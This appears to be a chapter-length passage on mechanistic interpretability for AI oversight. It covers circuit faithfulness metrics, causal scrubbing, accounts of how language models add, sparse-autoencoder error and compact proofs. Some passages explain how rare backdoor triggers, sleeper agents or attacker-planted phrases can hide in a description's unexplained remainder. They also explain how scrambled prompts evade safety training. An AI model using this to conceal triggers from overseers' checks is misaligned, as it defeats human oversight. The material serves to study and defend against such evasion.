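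Some omissions are harmless for both worst-case and average-case claims. If a stray weight can move each logit by at most 0.01, it cannot change any answer where the two logits are more than 0.02 apart. A description without that weight therefore supports a worst-case claim about all such inputs. A worst-case claim requires knowing the largest effect the omitted parts can have, while an average-case claim requires only their average effect, provided no failure is enormously costly. A failure that happens once in a million uses and costs £10 million adds £10 to the average cost of each use.

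Faithfulness scores are nearly always averages.

### Scoring by ablation

To score a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how well the model still performs. Disabling a component in this way is called ablation. If m is some measure of performance, the usual score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m(model) comes from the intact model and m(nothing) from a model with every component ablated. If the model scores 5, the circuit alone 4.6 and the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 90%.

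*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs faithfulness with completeness, which measures what happens when researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since nothing else should be able to do its job. In practice, other parts of the model often can. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 story prompts, and 14 of the circuits reached a faithfulness of 95%. But removing the circuit cut the probability of the model's chosen word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases, because other pathways supported the same word for some prompts.

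Ablating a component means replacing its value, and researchers have to choose the replacement. On the inputs (5, 1, 1), (5, 1, 3) and (5, 1, 5), neuron P of the near/far network takes the values 2, 0 and 0. Zero ablation sets P to 0. Mean ablation sets it to ⅔, a value it never takes on these inputs. Resampling ablation copies its value from a randomly chosen run, so P gets 2 or 0.

These choices can give very different scores, but none of them would reveal T on ordinary data. If the last number is 100 or less in every run, T is always 0, so its mean and every resampled value are also 0. A description without T then scores 100% under all three methods.

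### Causal scrubbing step by step

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* extends resampling from single components to whole hypotheses. The researcher writes down which quantities the network supposedly computes, how they depend on one another, and which part of the network holds each one. The algorithm then makes every swap that the hypothesis implies should be harmless, all in the same run. (With interchange interventions, by contrast, researchers usually check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.)

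Suppose the hypothesis is that the near/far network takes the average, finds the distance and compares it with 1, and that T is irrelevant. One scrubbed run might go like this:

1. Pick a reference input, such as 5, 1, 1. Its distance is 2 and the answer is "far".
2. Only the distance should matter to the output, so pick another input with a distance of 2, such as 0, 2, 3.
3. Only the average and the last number should matter to the distance. The average of 0 and 2 is 1, so take the attention layer's output from another input with that average, such as 2, 0, 9. Take the last number from another input that ends in 3, such as 7, 7, 3.
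4. T should not matter at all, so take its value from any input, such as 4, 4, 9.
5. Run the rest of the network on these pieces. P is 0, Q is 2 and T is 0, so the "far" logit is 2, the "near" logit is 1, and the answer is still "far".

A worse hypothesis would fail. If it said that the network only checks whether the last number is below the average, step 2 could pick 2, 1, 1, where the distance is 0.5, and the answer would change to "near".

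After many such runs, researchers compare the scrubbed model's average loss with that of the intact model. The fraction of loss recovered is 100% if the two losses are equal and 0% if scrubbing raises the loss as much as some baseline change, such as shuffling the correct answers.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that had learned to recognise balanced brackets, such as (()) but not )(. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening brackets as closing ones, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. When the researchers also specified where the first two heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. Specifying this for the third head instead gave 84%, and specifying it for all three gave 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so errors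 in them have more chances to lower the percentage.

Whether 72% is good depends on the baseline. The loss was 0.0003 for the intact model, 1.22 for the scrubbed model, and 4.30 when the answers were shuffled. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that reported a 26% chance of balance for every string would have had a loss of 0.57, less than half the scrubbed model's. The scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but it was very confident when it was wrong.

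### Thirty-five per cent of an accepted story

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appears early in a passage and the text later reaches "Durs", the head attends to the "ley" that followed "Durs" the first time and makes "ley" a more likely next token. In the usual account, an earlier head labels each token with the token before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose label matches the current token, and copies that labeled token.

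*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on a two-layer model. The claim about what the head searches for recovered 51% of the loss, the claim about the labels 79%, and the claim about what it copies 90%. Together they recovered 35%. The researchers then revised the hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The usual account | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to nearby tokens | 62% |
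| The head also compares the last three tokens, instead of one | 76% |
| As above, with four first-layer heads left unsimplified | 91% |
| As in the third row, with three of those heads treated as if they attended only to the current token when forming the search | 86% |

The researchers preferred the explanation that recovered 86% of the loss to the one that recovered 91%, because the 91% version scored higher partly by being less specific about what the four heads do. An overseer who saw only the two percentages would probably choose the 91% version.

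Redwood Research lists several ways for a false hypothesis to pass. Scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis can also look better than it should if it omits a circuit that counteracts a rule of thumb. Scrubbing also uses only inputs from the dataset. If 5, 1, 101 is among them, step 4 will occasionally pick it. T will then be 1 and the answer will flip to "near", but one flip in a million runs barely changes the average.

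A few months later, one of the method's creators wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The researcher proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. That seems a better test for an overseer, who often wants the explanation in order to find such inputs.

### When the method changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the best-known circuit in a language model, the part of GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues changed seemingly minor details of the test. Cutting connections instead of whole components gave much higher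 scores, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

The faithfulness score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Neither average describes the circuit's behavior on either prompt. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, and Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

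They don't think one method is always right. Mean ablation keeps whatever is the same across all the prompts, including the information that the next word should be a name, while zero ablation destroys it. Researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should therefore use zero ablation, and those who take that mechanism for granted should use mean ablation. In effect, the two methods measure faithfulness on different tasks, so researchers need to report the ablation method with any faithfulness score.

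Faithfulness scores can be misleading even with resampling. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) started from known circuits, made altered versions of equal size, and compared their faithfulness scores with how well they reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. Sometimes the worse circuit scored higher. In some cases an altered circuit outscored the known mechanism while reproducing substantially less of the behaviour.

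### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplification that works on familiar data also works on new data. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. The researchers simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the strongest few directions in its queries and keys, a common first step in interpretability.

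With as few as four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. The strongest directions seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and to miss finer ones that the original needed.

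Another simplification, which made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, erred in the opposite direction. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better.

An overseer who relied on the first simplification would underestimate what the model can do in new situations, which is dangerous if the ability is harmful. One who relied on the second would overestimate the model's reliability.

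Friedman and colleagues also found the gap in larger models, which they trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when they simplified a single attention head that helped copy names from earlier in a program. This left 75% of predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in a language the model wasn't trained on. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

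A weak direction can still be necessary. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports an experiment on a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only the network's two strongest directions preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature but reduced accuracy to chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions.

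### How language models add

Addition in language models is a good test of all this, because researchers have given three descriptions of it that sound incompatible.

The first comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic found that when the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum and another finds its last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the second path as working like a lookup table. One feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The tracing method (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., *Circuit Tracing*) follows computations through a replacement model trained to imitate parts of the original, with error terms for whatever the imitation misses.

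The second description, from Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), extends the clock from modular addition to ordinary sums. They found that three models represent a number as a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a helix. To add 36 and 59, take the circle that repeats every 10. Each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. The numbers 94 and 96 are so close to 95 on this circle that a little noise would make them hard to tell apart.

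To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in the activations for the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. Patching in only the part that fitted the helix, which takes nine components, raised it by 7.21. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no real effect. They also found that a few attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, some layers of neurons build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

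In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached the third description, a "bag of heuristics". They studied all four basic operations and found circuits with an average faithfulness of 96% under mean ablation. In these circuits, about 200 neurons per layer carried out most of the computation in the middle and late layers, and most of them responded to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active when the answer lies between 150 and 180. Another might respond to answers that end in 8, which would leave 158, 168 and 178. Many weak heuristics like these together usually pick out 158, though none does so alone.

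| Description | Models | Inputs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size plus last digit (Anthropic) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Traced sums such as 36 + 59 | A traced graph, without a comparable score |
| Helix and clock (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | In GPT-J, the helix restores 86% of the effect of full patching |
| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B | 96% faithfulness; 91% of the top neurons match a listed type of pattern |

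### Whether the three accounts conflict

These accounts conflict less than their names suggest. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, as Haiku's lookup features do. The line and the circle that repeats every 100 give the rough size. A neuron that responds to even numbers is a heuristic in one account and a wave that repeats every 2 in another. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J follow waves with the same periods as the helix. Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same model, so the two teams may well have been describing many of the same neurons.

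The disagreement is about whether anything organises the neurons. If the clock account is right, a single rule (add the angles) covers every sum, whereas a bag of heuristics consists of separate rules, each with gaps. Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristics account by disabling all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts that fitted those neurons' pattern, and by less on other prompts.

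A patchwork would produce that result, but a clock might too. In Yip and colleagues' modular addition networks, for example, disabling the neurons for one part of the circle would presumably reduce accuracy on some sums more than others, even though the neurons together compute a single integral. An explanation of how the neurons combine would be more informative, but neither account fully provides one. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods, especially in Llama 3.1 8B.

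Later work has added detail without settling the question. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sets out the evidence for both algorithms and heuristics and tries to connect them through a layer-by-layer account of Llama 3 8B. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. That finding appeared in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), where "modular" refers to these separate circuits, not to remainders. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the heuristic neurons do the same job when a sum appears in words or code. It scores circuits by ablating neurons only from layer 16 onwards and leaves every attention head intact, so a high score would show less than the same score in a test that ablates everything outside the circuit.

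The most useful later result for an overseer may be an explanation of arithmetic errors. *Close enough?* summarises an account by Wen and colleagues in which wrong answers to long sums, such as those with ten digits, tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. Schaffner wanted a reduction to provide this kind of correction.

### A familiar name for a patchwork

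When we say that a model "adds", we may assume that everything true of addition is true of the model, including that it works for numbers of any size. None of the three accounts supports that. GPT-J got 80.5% of two-digit sums right, and Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%. In GPT-J, the main direction that tracks a number's size also jumps sharply at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this to mean that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. An overseer who was told that GPT-J "uses the clock algorithm for addition" would have no reason to expect a change at 100.

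The main scores also leave out the models' mistakes by design, because both teams patched or ablated only on prompts that the model answered correctly. This is a sensible way to study how a model gets sums right, but it means the 96% is not evidence about the sums it gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues examined a sample of those separately. They expected too few heuristics to apply to the failed prompts, but found that slightly more did, and that these gave the right answer less support in total.

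The description "bag of heuristics" can also mislead. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the types of pattern by hand and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with one of them. Sorting neurons into types one at a time would make even a well-organised mechanism look like a collection of unrelated heuristics.

For two-digit sums, the evidence supports the presence claim that these models contain and use circular codes for numbers, along with some average-case claims. It doesn't extend to longer numbers or to newer, much stronger models. Models that split numbers into single digits must at least do something extra to combine the digits.

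### How much to expect from pseudocode

If two-digit addition is this hard to describe, translating a whole language model into detailed pseudocode looks very ambitious. The main reason for modest expectations is that the pseudocode will be worst for small, rarely active mechanisms, such as a trigger like T. Networks contain many weak connections that are individually negligible but jointly important. Researchers find the strong connections first because patching them has the clearest effects, so their pseudocode will be best for a model's largest and most frequently used mechanisms. Adding lines until the description is exact would make it about as long as the network.

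Redwood Research also considers it possible that most of what powerful systems do has no explanation that people could understand. A team member later doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model, and was glad to have stopped trying to produce one.

One response is to build networks that are easier to describe. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports on models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Their circuits are considerably more faithful in fine detail than earlier ones, though the researchers call them "by no means maximally faithful" and found even part of causal scrubbing much harder to pass than mean ablation. This is progress, but it helps only with models that developers train this way.

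The other reply is that few safety claims need a description of the whole program. Alex's guarantee about the MD5 network, for example, needed only its last two layers. An overseer can accept a rough description of most of a model if the claim depends on a small part with an exact description, and if there is a known limit on how much the rest of the model can affect that part. Simple arithmetic gave that limit for the MD5 network, but nobody has a comparable limit for the parts of a language model that a circuit leaves out.

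## The unexplained remainder and what it could contain

The remainder is the part of a network's computation or behaviour that a given description does not explain. Every description of a language model so far has left a remainder. Whether it matters for safety depends on what it contains.

### Noise, undiscovered structure and inexpressible structure

Part of the unexplained remainder may be noise, meaning variation in the activations that the network doesn't use. Part may be undiscovered structure, which researchers could describe with their existing tools if they had more features or more data. The rest may be inexpressible structure, which researchers cannot describe in their chosen vocabulary however many features they add.

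A sparse autoencoder, for example, describes activations only in terms of directions. Suppose a model stores the time of day as a position on a circle, and the autoencoder can use only one direction at a time. With four evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed times are 45° from the nearest direction, and the description misses half of their squared length. With 12 directions it misses at most 7%, and with 100 at most 0.1%. But the description is then a list of 100 separate features, which leaves out the fact that they form a circle. Structure that the autoencoder can't express can therefore remain even when the measured error is tiny.

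Attention is a more serious case. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which were used to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, take the attention shares on each prompt as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed the letter B passing from the list of options to the answer. It could not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step seems to happen when the model computes where to attend.

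Noise is hard to distinguish from structure. The values in the middle of the MD5 network look random to anyone who hasn't identified the algorithm, yet the output depends on them. A rough test is to see how much a larger dictionary of features reduces the error. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Gao and colleagues compared GPT-2's activations with random numbers. By their fitted curves, a dictionary 100 times larger would cut the reducible error by about 70% on the activations but only 17% on the random numbers. Noise would produce slow improvement, but so could structure that the dictionary can't express.

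### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error that these autoencoders leave in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the share of variance that a dictionary of n features left unexplained was close to

0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317.

By this formula, a dictionary of 16,000 features leaves 31% unexplained, one with a million features leaves 22%, and no dictionary would get below 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation, and other methods might beat it.

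Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation to the autoencoder's error, and it predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. Shrinkage alone can't explain the directions of the predicted errors. The autoencoders do shrink activations by about 10%, and if that were their only flaw, the error would be perfectly predictable because it would always be a tenth of the activation. They also seem to miss large regions of the activation space almost entirely.

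As the autoencoders grew, the predictable part of the error shrank. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant for a given number of active features. Engels and colleagues therefore suspect that the predictable part contains the features still to be discovered, and that a sparse autoencoder cannot learn the unpredictable part. That would make the unpredictable part inexpressible structure, but the direct evidence is modest, since new autoencoders trained on each part left 59% of the unpredictable part unexplained and 54% of the predictable part.

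Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. This is some evidence that neither is noise, though almost any sizeable change to a model's activations affects its predictions. Follow-up studies cited by Engels and colleagues found that autoencoder errors do no more damage than equally large shifts towards other real activations.

The size of the error is easy to predict, which may be the most useful finding for an overseer. A linear probe on the activation accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in error size, and large autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same tokens as small ones. Researchers could therefore warn an overseer which inputs a description captures least accurately.

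Undiscovered features are also likely to be rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Two common kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most often active. Other designs recovered up to 43%. A rarely active trigger is the kind of feature that these tools are worst at finding.

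### High scores that hide a large remainder

Suppose activations have a total variance of 1,000, with 999 of it along a single direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains 99.97% of the total.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports almost exactly this in Qwen-2.5-7B, where a few enormous values dominate the activations. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. Removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the error outside it by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, so some of the remainder had come from the autoencoders themselves.

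A few tokens can distort a score in the same way. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) excluded fewer than one token in a thousand from its explained-variance scores, which those tokens would otherwise have dominated. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, they accounted for essentially all of the error.

Variance is also a poor guide to importance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a model's activation pattern for a concept into two parts. One part, a combination of directions that make the model more likely to produce particular words, accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they replaced this part with the matching part for another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the other part. A description that explained 93% of the variance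 could therefore have missed most of what mattered for that task.

### How much ability is missing

Another way to measure a remainder is to run the model on the description alone and see how much worse it gets. Researchers usually measure this by the loss in nats, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 37% gives a loss of about 1 nat.

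*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) did this for a method that decomposes weights instead of activations. The method wrote the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model as sums of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. About 10,000 pieces were in use. A second network, trained alongside, estimated each piece's importance for each token, and on average only 205 pieces had any importance for a given token.

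They then converted each version's loss into a share of training, by finding the point at which the original model had been equally good:

| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces switched on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
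| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The gap between 2.71 and 3.02 is as large as the model's entire improvement over the last 92% of its training, which corresponds to a score of 8%. An earlier sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, placed in a single layer of GPT-4, scored 10% on the same scale. Bushnaq and colleagues covered every layer, so their method compares well, but they caution that the comparison may be unfair because the two models were trained differently.

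The pieces marked as unimportant for a given token are a remainder too. Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much harm this remainder could do by searching for the combination of unimportant pieces whose removal would change the output most. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, which is a drastic change. The researchers don't think a good decomposition should withstand every such search, but pieces that seem not to matter for a given token can still matter a great deal when the wrong combination is removed.

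### Error nodes and the prompts that researchers could trace

In an attribution graph, features approximate the outputs of the model's layers of neurons, and an error node adds whatever is missing on each prompt. If a layer outputs 10 and the features supply 8.8, the error node supplies 1.2. The total is 10 however poor the features are, so a graph can reproduce the model's output without explaining it. An error node feeds later parts of the graph, but it has no inputs and nobody can interpret it.

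Ameisen and colleagues measured how much the features miss, and reported a reconstruction error of 11.5% for a small 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without error nodes, the version of the small model built from features gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

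They also measured how much of each graph depends on error nodes. In the small model, about 80% of the input to important nodes came from features or from the prompt, but only 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output followed paths that avoided error nodes. The second figure is lower because the average path had 2.3 steps, and 0.8 to the power of 2.3 is about 0.6. Long chains of reasoning would therefore be harder to trace than short ones, even if every step were equally well explained.

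*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the figure most relevant to an overseer. The researchers felt that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These percentages cannot be converted into one another because one is a share of variance, another of paths and another of prompts.

The failures were sometimes complete. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with the words scrambled, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The features were learned from ordinary text, so one would expect them to do badly on such a prompt. People also use prompts like this to get around a model's safety training.

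Another case shows how an unexplained remainder weakens claims that a model is not doing something. In about half of the poems they examined, researchers found that features for the word that would end the second line of a rhyming couplet were active before Haiku began writing that line. They could not tell whether, in the other half, the model had not planned ahead or had planned with features that their dictionary lacked.

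### Why a high score does not show that a mechanism is absent

Barez and colleagues warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly." For hidden mechanisms, the argument behind this warning goes as follows:

1. Every available description of a language model leaves a remainder.
2. The remainder has room for a dangerous mechanism.
3. A mechanism that is rarely active barely changes an average score.
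4. So a high average score cannot support the claim that the network contains no such mechanism.

A example with invented numbers shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a hidden behaviour occurs on one token in ten million, and a description that omits it is wrong by 10 nats on that token. (An error of 10 nats can turn a probability of 90% into one of 0.004%.) Omitting the behaviour then changes the average loss by 10/10,000,000, or 0.000001 nats. Suppose also that disabling everything the description covers would raise the loss by 3 nats, and that the description explains 99% of this increase. The unexplained 1% is 0.03 nats, which could contain 30,000 behaviours of the same size. If the description explained 99.99%, the remainder could still contain 300. The description would have to explain about 99.99997% to reduce the remainder to the size of this one behaviour.

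Reporting the largest error on any token, as well as the average, would help only if the test data happened to include the behaviour.

A high score supports a weaker claim of absence. If only 0.03 nats per token are unexplained, a behaviour that shifts the loss by 10 nats can occur on at most 0.3% of tokens. This assumes that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, which researchers can ensure by using KL divergence. The score therefore rules out strong, common mechanisms missing from the description, but most of the mechanisms that worry overseers are rare.

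### Objections to the argument

Nobody seriously disputes that a remainder exists, but some of it may be an artefact of the tools. Delisle and Tan removed a third of the hidden error in one model by changing only how they trained the autoencoder. If better tools could remove the rest, there would be no remainder to worry about, but so far no tool has come close.

The claim that a dangerous mechanism would fit into the remainder is easier to challenge. A model that deceives its overseers over many steps has to plan, keep track of what they know and write convincingly. It would use the same mechanisms for ordinary tasks, and researchers tend to find large, frequently used mechanisms first. This is a good reason to doubt that a whole dangerous ability could stay hidden in a small remainder, but a trigger for one could more easily go unnoticed. The sleeper agent needed both the ability to write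 insecure code and a way of responding to the year. Researchers might completely explain how it writes insecure code and still miss how it responds to the year.

One might also doubt that training would produce a rarely active mechanism. In the example, learning the behaviour would improve the average loss by only a millionth of a nat, so training would barely reinforce it. Networks also generalise to unseen inputs, which suggests that they rely heavily on rules shared across inputs. Harmful behaviour on a rare input would then usually be a by-product of a mechanism that is also active on other inputs, where researchers could find it.

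That expectation seems reasonable for ordinary pretraining, although language models also memorise many obscure facts. It is much less reassuring if somebody deliberately trains in the behaviour, which can then be common in the training data but rare in the overseer's tests. For example, an attacker could include a secret phrase in thousands of training examples, and the phrase might never occur in a test set.

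The best reply to the conclusion is that an overseer can look for a specific mechanism without explaining everything else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of containing a trigger. Researchers test a search method by planting triggers in similar models, and it finds 80% of them. If the method then finds nothing in the real model, the chance of a trigger falls to about 0.2%. This result supports the claim that the model has no trigger, without relying on the explanation score. But the 80% may be too high, because real triggers may be harder to find than planted ones. And under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain planted behaviours.

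Other safeguards can cover some of the gap. If a separate system reviews all the code a model writes, it might catch a vulnerability that nobody predicted. Safeguards help most when they can detect what the explanation misses. Behavioural tests would miss the same trigger if they used the same ordinary prompts that were used to score the explanation.

### How much remainder each safety claim can tolerate

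Researchers can establish that a model contains a particular mechanism with almost any remainder left unexplained. The traced prompts are enough to show that Haiku has features for Texas that affect its answer about Dallas, even though the researchers could not trace three quarters of the prompts.

A description can support an average-case claim only if the average effect of the remainder is smaller than the claim's margin. For example, a description that is off by 0.31 nats cannot support a forecast of the loss to within 0.1 nats. Whether the remainder is noise or structure makes little difference, as long as researchers measure it on the distribution the claim is about.

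Even if the unexplained remainder is only noise, a worst-case claim requires a known upper limit on its effect, and proving the claim requires tracking the approximation error through every layer.

Claiming that a network lacks a mechanism requires showing that the unexplained remainder could not contain it. A remainder that accounts for little of the variance can still contain the mechanism, as the experiment with 6% to 7% of the variance shows. A large remainder would be acceptable if it could not affect the outputs that matter, as in the MD5 network after the edit to its final neuron. Nobody can show this for a language model, so claims that a language model lacks a mechanism have to rely on targeted searches and other evidence.

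An intervention claim can hold despite an unexplained remainder if the edit doesn't change that remainder. Attribution graphs assume this by keeping their error nodes fixed, but in the real network an edit can change the unexplained part too. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of edits in the graphs with their effects in the real network. One layer after the edit, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A claim about an edit near the output can therefore hold with a larger remainder than a claim about an edit near the start.

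A persistence claim requires the remainder to stay tolerable after further training and in new settings, so researchers have to measure it again each time. The scrambled malware request shows how much the remainder can grow on an unfamiliar prompt. Further training could also change mainly the remainder, and the model would then behave differently even though the old description was still right about everything it covers.

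## Proofs and estimates as tests of how much is understood

Faithfulness scores and shares of explained variance measure how closely a description matches a network on sampled inputs. Another test is what people can work out from the description. Someone who understands how a network operates should be able to prove something about its accuracy, or calculate it, with less computation than running the network on every input. Measured completeness scores an explanation by the guarantee or estimate it yields for a given amount of computation.

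### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers they trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no layers of neurons. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The most obvious way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16,777,216 possible sequences. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations but no understanding of how the network works. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, but researchers call such a bound vacuous because it is useless. A compact proof uses knowledge of the network's mechanism to guarantee a high accuracy with little computation.

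Gross and colleagues found that the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next number down, and that it copies whatever it attends to. On the sequence 20, 19, 10, 5, it therefore gives 77% of its attention to 20 and 23% to 19. With average figures for the 151 networks, the logit for 20 is about 12 higher than the logit for 19. On the sequence 20, 19, 19, 19, 20 gets 53.4% of the attention and the three 19s together get 46.6%, so the difference is only about 1.5.

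The last number in the sequence also affects the logits through a direct connection, typically by about 2.5 in either direction. A thorough proof would check this connection's effect on each sequence. A proof that uses less computation assumes the worst case, in which the connection lowers the logit for 20 by 2.5 and raises the logit for 19 by 2.5. That would erase a lead of 1.5, so this proof has to count 20, 19, 19, 19 as an error even if the network gets it right. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case approach pessimal ablation. It resembles the ablations researchers use to score circuits, except that it gives the unexplained parts whatever values would most harm the network's performance.

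They wrote 102 proof strategies, which differ in how much of the mechanism they use and where they assume the worst. Here are five of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat groups of smaller numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
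| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify the attention and the direct connection, with crude limits on the error | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The second proof relies on a mathematical property of this kind of network. To certify 20, 7, 12, 5, it is enough to check sequences that keep the largest and last numbers and repeat one of the others, such as 20, 7, 7, 5 and 20, 12, 12, 5. This reduces the computation the proof requires by a factor of about four million.

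The third and fourth proofs take about the same amount of computation, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. The better one uses the fact that some parts of the network hardly depend on certain numbers in the sequence. Without that fact, a proof may add together two worst cases that can't happen at once, because one requires the largest number to be 20 and the other requires 50. Under the same proof strategy, bounds also tended to be tighter when the explanation was more faithful, meaning that the network's attention came closer to the simple pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value compact proofs because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

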